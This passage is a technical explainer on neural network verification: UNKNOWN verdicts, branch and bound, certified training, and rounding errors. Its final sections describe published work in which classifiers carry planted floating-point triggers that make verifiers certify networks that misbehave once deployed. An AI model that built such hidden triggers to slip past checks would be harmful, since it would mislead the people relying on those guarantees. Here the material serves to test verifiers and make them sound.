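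The triangle relaxation cannot distinguish solvable puzzles from unsolvable ones in these networks. On [0, 1], the upper line for ReLU(x − 0.5) is x/2, so the relaxation allows t(x) = x − 2(x/2) = 0 for every x. If every input is 0.5, each clause's terms add up to 1.5 and its neuron outputs 0, so the bound is −0.5 for every puzzle. A verifier therefore has to branch, and fixing the phases of the v neurons with pre-activation x − 0.5 can create up to 2^v subproblems, or about 10^30 with 100 variables.

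This describes the worst case, and particular instances can be much easier. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark has 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable random puzzles with up to 100 variables. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright decided all 100. NNV and N2v found counterexamples for all 50 solvable puzzles but proved none of the other 50 networks safe, which requires ruling out every assignment instead of finding a single input.

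### Making an equivalent network harder to verify

The difficulty also depends on how a network computes its function. Relusplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, takes a verification problem and rewrites the network to make stable neurons unstable. The rewritten network gives the same outputs but is harder to verify.

A simple identity shows how this is possible. For any number a, ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z lies between 1 and 3 on the input region. The neuron is stable and outputs z, so a verifier needs no relaxation for it. Setting a = z − 2 gives

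z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

The right-hand side has two ReLUs whose pre-activations both lie in [−1, 1], so both are unstable. If the verifier replaces the first ReLU with a lower line of slope 0.5 and the second with its upper line, the lower bound on the whole expression is z − 0.5, which is 0.5 too low even though the function has not changed. Splitting either ReLU at zero removes the error, but a network with many such neurons may need many extra splits.

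The competition's Relusplitter benchmark contains 120 original and rewritten problems, and the rewritten ones have three times the time limit of the originals. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 120. NeuralSAT and ACT each decided 108, PyRAT 94 and SuperSimple 52.

### Margins close to zero

A bound has to be more accurate when the true margin is small. In the small network, the smallest margin at radius ε is 2.5 − 2ε, so it approaches zero as ε approaches 1.25. As the earlier example at ε = 1.2 showed, this adds work for input splitting but not for ReLU splitting:

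| ε | Smallest margin | Successive halvings of x1 | Successive ReLU splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 0.1 | 5 | 2 |
| 1.24 | 0.02 | 7 | 2 |
| 1.249 | 0.002 | 11 | 2 |

At ε = 1.24, the box that reaches x1 = ε is the hardest to prove. Its linear bound becomes positive only when its width is below about 0.0202. The full range of x1 is 2.48 wide. Six halvings give a width of 0.0388, which is too large, and a seventh gives 0.0194. The search discards every other box immediately, so the tree has 15 nodes.

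In this example, making the margin ten times smaller adds only three or four halvings. With more inputs, the work can grow much faster. If a verifier had to halve each of five inputs seven times, it could create 2^35 boxes, or about 34 billion.

Counterexamples can also be rare when the smallest margin is just below zero. At ε = 1.26 the smallest margin is −0.02, and counterexamples fill only about 0.4% of the square, compared with about 9% at ε = 1.5. In this small network, a gradient attack can still find the thin strip of counterexamples along the edge, but random sampling usually needs hundreds of points to hit it.

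### Activations that stay curved

ReLU splitting ends after finitely many steps because ReLU is made of two straight pieces. Many networks instead use curved functions, such as sigmoid, tanh, sine or GeLU. These remain curved on both sides of a split, so each subproblem still needs a relaxation.

For example, on an interval of width w, the straight line joining the ends of the curve x² is too high by w²/4 in the middle. On [−1, 1] this error is 1. Halving the interval once reduces it to 0.25, and halving it five times reduces it to about 0.001, but it never reaches zero. A verifier can still prove a positive margin once the errors are small enough, but splitting never turns every subproblem into an exact linear program.

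*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces GenBaB, a method for such networks. It must choose both a neuron and where to split its interval, since zero is no longer the natural choice. GenBaB picks the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. For sine on [−2, 3], for example, it splits at 1.52 instead of the midpoint, 0.5. It calculates these points in advance and stores them in a table, which took under two minutes for each of the simpler networks.

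GenBaB chooses which neuron to split by estimating the new margin bound for each possible split. The estimate includes some linear terms that BaBSR, the older method for ReLU networks, ignores. To include them, GenBaB uses linear bounds that the verifier has already computed for each neuron from the input.

The tests used CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 1/255, with a limit of 300 seconds. Shi and colleagues first removed images that plain CROWN could prove and images on which an attack succeeded. The table shows how many of the remaining 100 images α,β-CROWN proved with and without branching:

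| Activation and network size | Without branching | With GenBaB |
|---|---|---|
| Sine, 4 layers of 100 neurons | 4 | 60 |
| Sine, 4 layers of 500 neurons | 4 | 22 |
| GeLU, 4 layers of 100 neurons | 44 | 82 |
| Sigmoid, 4 layers of 100 neurons | 28 | 58 |
| Tanh, 6 layers of 100 neurons | 6 | 10 |

The choice of which neuron to split accounted for most of the gain. On the smaller sine network, a version that used the BaBSR estimate to choose neurons and split every interval in the middle proved robustness for only 9 images. Better estimates raised this to 56, and better splitting points then raised it to 60.

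Branching made no difference on some other networks. On a digit classifier with nine layers and sigmoid activations, α,β-CROWN proved 62 of 100 images robust with or without branching, although the attack results showed that up to 92 could be robust. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds were too loose for branching to tighten sufficiently in the time available, possibly because the network had not been trained for robustness.

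When a network combines ReLU with other nonlinear functions, splitting only the ReLUs leaves errors from the other functions. Shi and colleagues tested this on 23 problems about a network that plans power generation, whose constraints include sines and squares. One problem had a counterexample. Splitting only ReLUs, the verifier proved 18 of the other 22 with its standard way of choosing neurons and 21 with GenBaB's. It proved all 22 when it could split every nonlinear function.

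### Memory, missing features and rounding

Some runs end without a verdict because the software cannot handle the network or the property. In the 2026 competition, Bright supported only ReLU activations in fully connected and convolutional networks. Agate could not process some operations that select part of an array, or properties with strict inequalities. SobolBox returns "unknown" for any network with more than 21,201 effective inputs, because its method of generating sample points supports no more than that.

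König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, measured the effect of such gaps. They gave five CPU-based verifiers one processor core, 3 GB of memory and an hour per problem. Only one of them, Marabou, supported max pooling, an operation that keeps the largest value in each small patch of an image. Marabou decided 5 of the 500 problems with max pooling. Three GPU-based verifiers also supported max pooling, and at least one of them decided 192 of the 500. The GPU runs had no fixed memory limit, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory.

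Memory also limits the search, because the verifier must store bounds and split conditions for each open subproblem, and a breadth-first search can have thousands open at once. The verifier can process smaller batches to save memory, but it then gets through fewer subproblems before the time limit.

Rounding can cause an UNKNOWN when the margin is very small. Suppose the small network's true minimum margin is 0.00002, and the verifier guards against rounding error by accepting a proof only if its bound exceeds 0.0001. Even an exact bound would be too small to count as a proof, and the verifier would find no counterexample because the true margin is positive.

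Tools can give opposite verdicts on such cases without any of them losing points. One extra benchmark in the competition's second track had 50 problems about a cruise-control system. α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the properties and refuted the other 16, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each refuted 17, so at least one property must have received both verdicts. None of the three tools received a penalty. The rule for counterexamples that pass only within a numerical tolerance allows this.

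### One tool's UNKNOWN can be another's proof

König and colleagues tested eight verifiers on 79 networks from the research literature, with 100 images per network. The networks classified handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 images, and the main comparison used a radius of 0.012. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time. The verifiers ran with their default settings, since ordinary users may not know how to tune them.

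No verifier was best on every problem. The table gives the results for the five CPU-based tools on ReLU networks without pooling:

| | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Decided by at least one tool | 1,913 | 972 |
| Decided by the best single tool | 1,799 (VeriNet) | 915 (Neurify) |
| Decided by all five tools | 42 | 0 |

On the digit networks, other tools decided 114 problems that VeriNet left undecided. Older CPU-based tools also remain useful. On digit networks with tanh activations, VeriNet decided 556 of 600 problems on a single CPU core, while the GPU-based tools that supported these networks decided only 319 between them. König and colleagues therefore suggest running several verifiers in parallel and stopping when one finds an answer.

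By 2026 one tool, α,β-CROWN, was much closer to being the best everywhere, with the highest or joint-highest score on 21 of the 24 regular benchmarks. But competitors can tune their tools for each benchmark in advance, so a user with the default settings may see more variation.

### Does UNKNOWN hint at either answer?

An UNKNOWN verdict by itself does not favour ROBUST or NONROBUST. It can still be informative for a particular tool on a particular kind of problem, if the tool is much better at finding one answer than the other. On some competition benchmarks, other tools decided every instance, so it is possible to look up what the correct answers were:

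| Tool and benchmark | Undecided | Property true | Property false |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperSimple, ACAS Xu | 94 | 85 | 9 |
| PyRAT, sentence classification | 33 | 31 | 2 |
| NNV, SAT ReLU | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| CORA, malware classification | 24 | 5 | 19 |
| CORA, aircraft maintenance | 17 | 0 | 17 |

Every property that NNV left UNKNOWN on the logic puzzles was true, while every property that CORA left UNKNOWN on the maintenance networks was false. These patterns come from each tool's strengths and the mix of problems, so they may not hold for another network. They are also statistical, so they can't be used to prove whether the property holds for a particular input.

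Treating UNKNOWN as NONROBUST can distort later results. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* gives an example with a small network that classifies breast cancer data from nine measurements. To find which measurements matter to a prediction, an algorithm goes through them in order. It uses the verifier to check whether the prediction stays the same when the current measurement varies together with the earlier ones already shown to be safe.

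The first five measurements are safe and the sixth has a counterexample. The verifier runs out of time on the seventh, so the standard method counts it as important and keeps it fixed from then on. The verifier then finds that the eighth is safe and runs out of time again on the ninth. The result lists the sixth, seventh and ninth as important, although the verifier found a counterexample only for the sixth.

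The paper's alternative puts the seventh measurement in a separate "unknown" group and lets it keep varying, which enlarges the input region in later queries. The verifier then finds counterexamples for the eighth and ninth measurements. The final answer has three measurements with counterexamples and one unknown, so a reader can see which parts of the explanation are based on evidence and which are the result of a timeout.

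### Predicting which runs will fail

Undecided runs use most of the computing time. In the experiments by Kaulen, König and Hoos, α,β-CROWN left 1,734 of 7,519 problems undecided. If nearly all of those runs reached the 600-second limit, they took up almost nine-tenths of its 326 hours of GPU time. Stopping them early would save most of that time without losing any answers.

Their method checks each run every 10 seconds. A statistical model, trained on earlier runs, estimates whether the verifier will finish before the time limit. If the model predicts a timeout with more than 99% confidence, the method stops the run and returns UNKNOWN.

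The model uses information fixed at the start, such as the prediction margin at the reference input, the first lower bound, the lowest margin an attack found and the number of unstable neurons. It also uses values that change during the search: the current bounds, the depth of the tree, the number of subproblems and the share already proved. A run with a very negative bound and a rapidly growing tree, for example, may have little chance of finishing.

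Across three verifiers and 11 sets of problems, the model caught on average 84% of the runs that would have timed out. It wrongly stopped 5% of those that would have succeeded, counting only runs that lasted beyond the first check. Total running time fell by 64% on average. The results for α,β-CROWN include these:

| Problems | Hours before | Hours after | Decided before | Decided after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
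| CIFAR-10, Marabou benchmark | 51.7 | 2.5 | 193 | 192 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.7 | 4.9 | 361 | 360 |
| Digits, five-layer network | 31.4 | 22.0 | 868 | 868 |
| Digits, small convolutional network | 1.3 | 1.0 | 979 | 969 |
| All 11 sets | 325.8 | 71.4 | 5,785 | 5,768 |

The model did worst on the small convolutional network, where it stopped ten runs that would have succeeded. α,β-CROWN had failed on only one of that network's 980 problems, so the model had almost no failed runs to learn from.

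The savings also leave out the time spent on training. Kaulen and colleagues trained a separate model for each verifier and set of problems, using runs allowed the full 600 seconds. The method is therefore most useful for checking many more inputs on the same network. It predicts only whether a run will finish, so a run it stops could have been heading for either ROBUST or NONROBUST.

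## Can training make verdicts less often UNKNOWN?

Better verifiers reduce the number of UNKNOWN verdicts for an existing network. Developers can also reduce that number through certified training, which makes a network easier to verify, but the resulting networks usually misclassify more unaltered images.

### Why some networks are easier to verify

Two networks can make the same predictions but need very different amounts of work to verify. Three variants of the small network at ε = 1 show why. Like the original, each predicts A throughout the square.

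- The first variant adds 2 to both pre-activations, so that h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2 + 2). Neither pre-activation can now be negative, so both neurons are stable. Raising the constant in A's score to 6.5 keeps the smallest margin at 0.5.
- The second variant uses the fact that h1 + h2 now always equals 2x1 + 4. It replaces both neurons with one, h = ReLU(2x1 + 4), and has a margin over B of 6.5 − h.
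- The third variant keeps the original neurons but raises the constant in A's score from 2.5 to 4.5, which adds 2 to every margin.

| Network | Smallest margin | Linear bound | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Stable neurons | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| One neuron | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Larger margin | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

With stable neurons, the linear bound is exact and the verifier doesn't need to branch. The interval bound is still loose because it ignores that x2 cancels between h1 and h2. Using one neuron removes that error too. In the last variant, the bounds are as loose as before, but the margin is larger than the error.

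The number of unstable neurons also affects verification time in practice. Of the two digit classifiers that Tjeng and colleagues compared, the one with more unstable neurons took almost forty times as long to verify.

### Training on attacked inputs

Training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is

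log(1 + the sum of e^(−margin) over all rival classes)

The loss falls as the margins grow. At the input (0, 0), the small network's margins over B and C are both 2.5, and the loss is 0.152.

Adversarial training uses the loss at attacked inputs instead:

1. For each training example, run an attack such as PGD to find an input in the region with a high loss.
2. Compute the loss at that input.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce it, and continue with the next batch of examples.

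At ε = 1, an attack on the small network can reach (1, 0), where the margin over B is 0.5 and the loss is 0.524, the highest in the square. On a larger network, an attack may miss the worst input, so the loss it finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

Adversarial training helps a network withstand attacks but does little to make its robustness easier to prove. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* reports that one adversarially trained network withstood attacks on 57.70% of ImageNet images at ε = 4/255. The best certified accuracy before that paper was 9.54%, on reduced-size images and at the smaller radius of 1/255.

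An early remedy was to train networks for properties that make verification easier. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) encouraged networks to have many zero weights and few unstable neurons. An unstable neuron's limits l and u have opposite signs, so the training loss can include a penalty that grows as the product l·u becomes more negative. This product is −4 for each neuron in the small network and 0 in the variant with stable neurons. Xiao and colleagues found that zero weights alone made some previously intractable problems solvable, and that stable neurons then made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

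### Training on interval bounds

IBP training computes the loss from lower bounds on the margins. Cross-entropy falls as margins rise, so this loss is never below the worst-case loss. For the small network at ε = 1, the interval bounds on the margins over B and C are −1.5 and 2.5, which give a loss of 1.716. Training can reduce this loss by increasing the true margins or by tightening the bounds.

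Starting directly at the full radius makes training unstable, because the intervals in an untrained network can become extremely wide. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the usual schedule:

1. Train for a few passes through the data on the ordinary loss. Some schedules omit this step.
2. Increase the training radius gradually from 0 to its final value. During this stage, the weight on the ordinary loss can fall while the weight on the interval loss rises.
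3. Train at the full radius until the end.

The final training radius can be larger than the one used for testing, which often raises certified accuracy at the expense of ordinary accuracy.

### Mixing attacks and bounds

The attack gives a loss that may be too low, and the intervals give one that may be far too high. Most of the leading methods now combine them. The simplest combination is MTL-IBP, from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*. Its name refers to multi-task learning, because it trains for two goals at once. The loss is

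L = (1 − α) L_adv + α L_ver

where L_adv is the loss at the attacked input, L_ver is the loss from the interval bounds, and α is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. (This α has nothing to do with the slopes in α-CROWN.) For the small network at ε = 1:

| α | MTL-IBP loss |
|---|---|
| 0 (attack only) | 0.524 |
| 0.01 | 0.536 |
| 0.5 | 1.120 |
| 1 (intervals only) | 1.716 |

Another method, SABR, computes interval bounds on a small box near the attacked input instead of on the whole region. Suppose the attack on the small network returns (1, 0) and the box has radius 0.2. SABR moves the centre to (0.8, 0) so that the box stays inside the square. Both pre-activations then lie in [0.4, 1.2], the margin over B is at least 0.1, and the loss is 0.687. This bound covers only the small box, so it can guide training, but a verifier must still check the full region afterwards to prove the network robust.

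The best α depends on the radius ε. On CIFAR-10, the paper found the best balance between ordinary and certified accuracy at an α between 0.001 and 0.01 for ε = 2/255, and at about 0.5 for ε = 8/255. Branch and bound is less effective at the larger radius, so training has to do more to keep the bounds tight.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Kaulen and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 networks with published settings, then tested each one with an attack and with CROWN without branching. The last column below shows the share of images that withstood the attack but that CROWN could not certify.

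| Training | ε | Ordinary accuracy | Certified by CROWN | Withstood attack | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 80.04% | 50.09% | 68.76% | 18.67% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 67.35% | 53.21% | 57.50% | 4.29% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.34% | 32.33% | 38.06% | 5.73% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.04% | 33.63% | 36.93% | 3.30% |

At 2/255, IBP training left far fewer images UNKNOWN than MTL-IBP did, mostly because more images were either misclassified or defeated by the attack. The share that withstood the attack was about 11 points lower, while certified accuracy was only about 3 points higher.

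IBP training makes it harder for a network to fit the data, because the interval rules add up the sizes of the weights and ignore their signs. The loss therefore penalises large weights even when their effects cancel. MTL-IBP with a small α restricts the network less, but the verifier then has to do more computation. For the original MTL-IBP network at 2/255, bounds that are quick to compute certified 51.35% of images, and branch and bound raised this to 63.24%.

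A developer can choose different points along this trade-off. In Kaulen and colleagues' tuned results at 2/255, one SABR network had higher ordinary accuracy than one MTL-IBP network (81.96% against 79.87%) but lower certified accuracy (64.11% against 64.54%). Kaulen and colleagues argue for comparing the whole range of trade-offs each method offers, because a comparison of single networks can favour either method depending on the settings.

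### Why tighter bounds can train worse

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) reports that none of the tighter relaxations it tested consistently outperformed interval bounds in training, and that they often led to lower certified robustness. This is surprising because linear bounds are usually tighter than interval bounds, so training on them might be expected to distort the network less and give better results.

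According to the paper, this happens because a training loss also has to be easy to minimise. Training follows the gradient of the loss, and the gradient is a poor guide if the loss jumps or bends sharply when the weights change. The losses from the tighter relaxations were either discontinuous or highly sensitive to small changes in the weights, while the interval loss was neither.

CROWN's switch between lower slopes can make a bound jump during training, just as it can make one fall after a split. For example, if a small change in the weights moves a neuron's limits from [−2.01, 1.99] to [−1.99, 2.01], the lower bound from CROWN's line drops from 0 to −1.99, while the interval bound stays at 0.

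If the problem is the shape of the loss, smoothing it should help. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) does this by replacing the loss at each setting of the weights with an average over nearby settings. On this view, tight bounds are still useful if the training method can handle them.

More recent tuning also weakens the case for plain interval bounds. CROWN-IBP uses interval bounds for the hidden neurons and a tighter linear bound for the output. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned CROWN-IBP and plain interval training (IBP) at a radius of 2/255, one CROWN-IBP network reached 76.33% ordinary and 60.94% certified accuracy, compared with 69.18% and 55.99% for an IBP network. Keeping more weight on the linear bounds until the end of training improved certified accuracy at this radius, but at 8/255 the weight had to fall almost to zero, leaving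 nearly pure interval training. The advantage of loose, smooth bounds therefore seems to depend on the radius.

A closer estimate of the worst-case loss does not guarantee a better network either. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* compared several training losses with a much more accurate estimate, obtained by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each margin. The losses closest to this estimate did not necessarily produce the networks with the best balance of ordinary and robust performance. The better losses were above the estimate at 2/255 and below it at 8/255.

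### The best certified accuracies of 2025 and 2026

The table gives CIFAR-10 results from 2025 and 2026, with ordinary accuracy first and certified accuracy second. CTBench is a 2025 benchmark that retrained the main methods under common conditions. AD-CERT is the method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). The last row is for the standard-width networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained for VNN-COMP 2026, described by Ladner and colleagues.

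| Source and method | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CTBench, MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% |
| Kaulen and colleagues, MTL-IBP | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
| *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
| Ladner and colleagues, MTL-IBP | 83.54% / 66.04% | 57.19% / 35.49% |

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) introduces another method, CC-DIST, which trains a certified network with the help of an adversarially trained one. It reached 81.55% ordinary accuracy and 64.60% certified accuracy at 2/255. On TinyImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes, Kaulen and colleagues raised the best certified accuracy at 1/255 from 27.73% to 30.67%.

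Progress has been much slower at 8/255. Plain IBP training had already reached a certified accuracy of 34.97% in 2021, less than one point below the best result in the table. SortNet, a 2022 network with an architecture designed to be robust, reached 40.39% at 8/255, higher than any of these ReLU networks, but only 56.94% at 2/255.

Small differences between these results mean little. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated their training with different random seeds, accuracies had a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points, about the size of the gap between AD-CERT and CC-DIST. Researchers in this field also commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images, which inflates the reported accuracies. At 2/255, choosing the settings on separate images gave worse trade-offs for every method Kaulen and colleagues tested.

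### What certified accuracy leaves open

Certified accuracy is only a lower limit on robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly throughout their regions. Adding the UNKNOWN share gives an upper limit:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ certified accuracy + UNKNOWN share

The lower limit assumes that every undecided image has a counterexample, and the upper limit assumes that none does.

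For the Challenging Certified Training study in the report by Ladner and colleagues, Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP, three with the standard seven-layer design (CNN-7) and three with wider versions of it. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 (4.99%) timed out.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Upper limit on robust accuracy |
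|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

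The robust accuracy of the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 is therefore between 60.28% and 74.61%, and that of the standard network is between 66.04% and 72.62%. α,β-CROWN can prove the standard network robust on more inputs, but either network could be more robust, because the standard network's range lies entirely inside the wide one's.

At 8/255 the ranges are much narrower, less than 1.5 points wide. Few verdicts are UNKNOWN, but the networks are also far less robust. The standard network classifies 57.19% of images correctly, and at least 20.36% of all test images are correctly classified but have a counterexample.

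### Is verification now the bottleneck?

Kaulen concludes from these timeouts that complete verification is "becoming a major computational bottleneck" for certified training. The 2,994 timed-out runs alone used about 830 hours of computing time and produced no verdict.

The VNN-COMP organisers used 60 of the problems in the competition. Kaulen chose ten per network to cover a range of difficulty, including three that had timed out at 1,000 seconds. The competition limit averaged about six minutes per problem. α,β-CROWN did best, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples, and left 22 problems undecided. Only 18 of the 60 had timed out in the earlier runs, so at least four of the 22 were problems it had solved when it had more time. SuperSimple, which does not branch, also found 11 counterexamples but proved nothing. The 37% undecided share is a poor guide to results on ordinary test images, because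 Kaulen chose many hard problems.

The evidence that verification is a bottleneck is strongest for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. If the wide network is robust on every undecided image, a perfect verifier would raise its certified accuracy by 14.33 points. The certified accuracies in the table of recent results differ by less than 2 points at this radius. Verification also uses most of the computing time here. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned MTL-IBP, they spent 237 hours on a search that trained up to 300 networks, and more than 1,300 hours verifying the best of them.

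At 8/255 the main obstacle is training, because even a perfect verifier could add at most 1.34 points to the certified accuracy of either network. Training also took more computing time on TinyImageNet, where the MTL-IBP search took 1,577 hours and verifying the results took 208.

Comparing training methods takes less verification time than measuring their certified accuracy precisely. On CIFAR-10, Kaulen and colleagues found nearly the same best networks with a limit of 100 seconds per image as with a limit of 1,000. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the shorter limit cut verification time from 1,311 hours to 208. The longer limit still gave higher certified accuracies, because some proofs take more than 100 seconds. Kaulen and colleagues recommend that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify, rather than use longer time limits to certify a few more images.

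## Can a ROBUST verdict be wrong?

Certified accuracy is a lower limit on robust accuracy only if the ROBUST verdicts behind it are correct. Researchers have proved the main methods in the earlier sections sound, but those proofs generally assume exact arithmetic and error-free code. A false ROBUST verdict can arise in three ways:

- The verifier rounds its numbers while computing a bound, and a bound that should be negative comes out positive.
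- The verifier proves a true statement about the network as a mathematical function, but the deployed program also rounds its numbers and computes different scores.
- The verifier's code has a bug, so it does not carry out the algorithm that its developers proved sound.

### How rounding changes a sum

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Take a calculator that keeps four digits and rounds to the nearest value after each step. Suppose a verifier uses it to compute a lower bound on a margin:

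1000 + 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.4 − 1000

The exact value is −0.2. The calculator first gets 1001. Subtracting 0.4 gives 1000.6, which the calculator rounds back to 1001, and the same happens the next two times it subtracts 0.4. Subtracting 1000 then leaves 1. The verifier returns ROBUST because this computed bound is positive, but the true bound is negative.

The result depends on the order of the steps. If the calculator subtracts 1000 before it handles the small numbers, nothing needs rounding and the answer is −0.2.

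The usual protection is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the original order, 1000.6 now becomes 1000. The next two results, 999.6 and 999.2, fit in four digits, and the final bound is −0.8. This is below the exact value, so it is sound but looser. On a network with a small positive margin, the same loss could turn a ROBUST verdict into UNKNOWN.

Real formats keep more digits but behave the same way. Single precision, the default in most machine learning software, keeps about seven decimal digits, and double precision keeps about sixteen. The sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, computed from left to right, gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

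Two papers from 2021 showed how to attack verifiers through numerical errors. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues built a network that triggers numerical errors in the optimisation solver a complete verifier relies on. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard exploited the difference between the verifier's arithmetic and the network's. According to Szász and colleagues, Jia and Rinard's attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precisions.

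Complete verifiers are especially vulnerable to rounding error because they can certify a network up to its true robustness limit. For the small network, a complete verifier can return ROBUST at ε = 1.2499, where the smallest margin is only 0.0002. The interval test on the margin stops certifying the network at ε = 0.625, where the smallest margin is still 1.25, so a small rounding error there would not make the verdict wrong.

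### When the deployed program computes different scores

A verifier that uses exact arithmetic can still return a verdict that is wrong for the deployed program. Suppose a developer writes A's score in the small network as 2.5 + M − M + h1, where M is 2^26 (67,108,864). In exact arithmetic M cancels, so the network is unchanged and robust at ε = 1.

In single precision, the numbers just above M are 8 apart, so 2.5 + M rounds to M. Subtracting M then leaves 0, and the program's score for A is just h1. At the input (1, 0), the program scores A at 1 and B at 3, so it predicts B. A program that computes M − M first, or that uses double precision, predicts A.

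Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program can produce. The order in which a program adds numbers depends on its software library, its hardware and how many inputs it processes at once. On parallel hardware, this order can vary between runs.

Outward rounding doesn't guarantee practical soundness, because it covers only the order of operations that the verifier follows. Suppose the verifier adds 1 + 1 and then 2^24 in single precision. Every step is exact, so outward rounding leaves the single value 2^24 + 2. A program that starts from 2^24 and adds 1 twice gets 2^24, which is outside the verifier's interval, because each 1 is lost to rounding. Szász and colleagues also prove that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always find the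 lowest possible result. They suspect that finding it is NP-hard in general.

### Networks that hide from verifiers

To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues planted triggers of this kind in a classifier of handwritten digits. Each trigger is a neuron that adds up a fixed list of numbers, including very large ones that cancel. One trigger adds 512 ones, then adds 2^53, and then subtracts it. In double precision this gives 512 in the written order, but 0 if 2^53 is added first. One result leaves the classifier's accuracy at 98.11%, and the other reduces it to 0.11%.

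The three order-based triggers were run in all eight combinations of two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of 1 or 10 images. A separate pair of networks is sensitive to precision, with one failing in single precision and the other in double.

They then tested eight verifiers on the networks: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. β-CROWN ran in three configurations, making ten configurations in total. A configuration passed if it certified none of the 100 test images.

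| Trigger | Where it changed the predictions | Configurations that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | one of two precisions, as designed | 10 of 10 |
| Order 1 | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order 2 | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order 3 | 0 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |

Changing only the batch size could activate a trigger. With one library on a GPU, the Order 1 network had an accuracy of 0.11% on single images and 98.11% on batches of ten. All the verifiers passed the test on this network because interval arithmetic in the written order covers the harmful result. DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono also passed on Order 2, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck because these methods don't guarantee it.

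The failures on the precision and Order 2 triggers are the strongest evidence, because real programs misclassified almost every image while verifiers certified some of those images. The Order 3 trigger (with 512 ones) did not activate in any environment tested, so failing on it matters only if a verifier should cover every possible order of additions. Szász and colleagues argue that it should, because it is very hard to know which orders a complex system may use.

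### Does rounding affect ordinary networks?

These networks contain deliberately planted triggers, so the results are weak evidence about networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray (2026) tested both kinds in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, using a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that computes with exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness. The main possible source of false verdicts is therefore rounding in the deployed program.

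The certifier computes a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much a margin can change per unit of distance between inputs. It returns ROBUST if every margin at the reference input is greater than L × ε, where ε is now a Euclidean distance. In the small network, the two layers that produce the margin over B each stretch distances by a factor of at most √2, so L is 2. The margin at (0, 0) is 2.5, so the check succeeds at every ε below 1.25.

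Murray found that rounding errors can invalidate a certificate based on a Lipschitz constant, even though the constant usually overstates how sensitive a network is and so leaves some room for error. On three image classifiers in single precision, a search found pairs of inputs that the program classified differently although the certifier had ruled this out. The inputs in each pair were only 0.00000004 to 0.000002 apart. In a 16-bit format the distances rose to 0.0004 to 0.009, still far below the radii of 0.141 to 0.3 normally used for these models.

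At those normal radii, an attack on every certified test image found no false verdicts. Rounding errors in these networks are tiny, and most certified images pass the check by a comfortable margin. But the certifier doesn't check how large the rounding errors are, so it can't detect when they are large enough to make a ROBUST verdict false.

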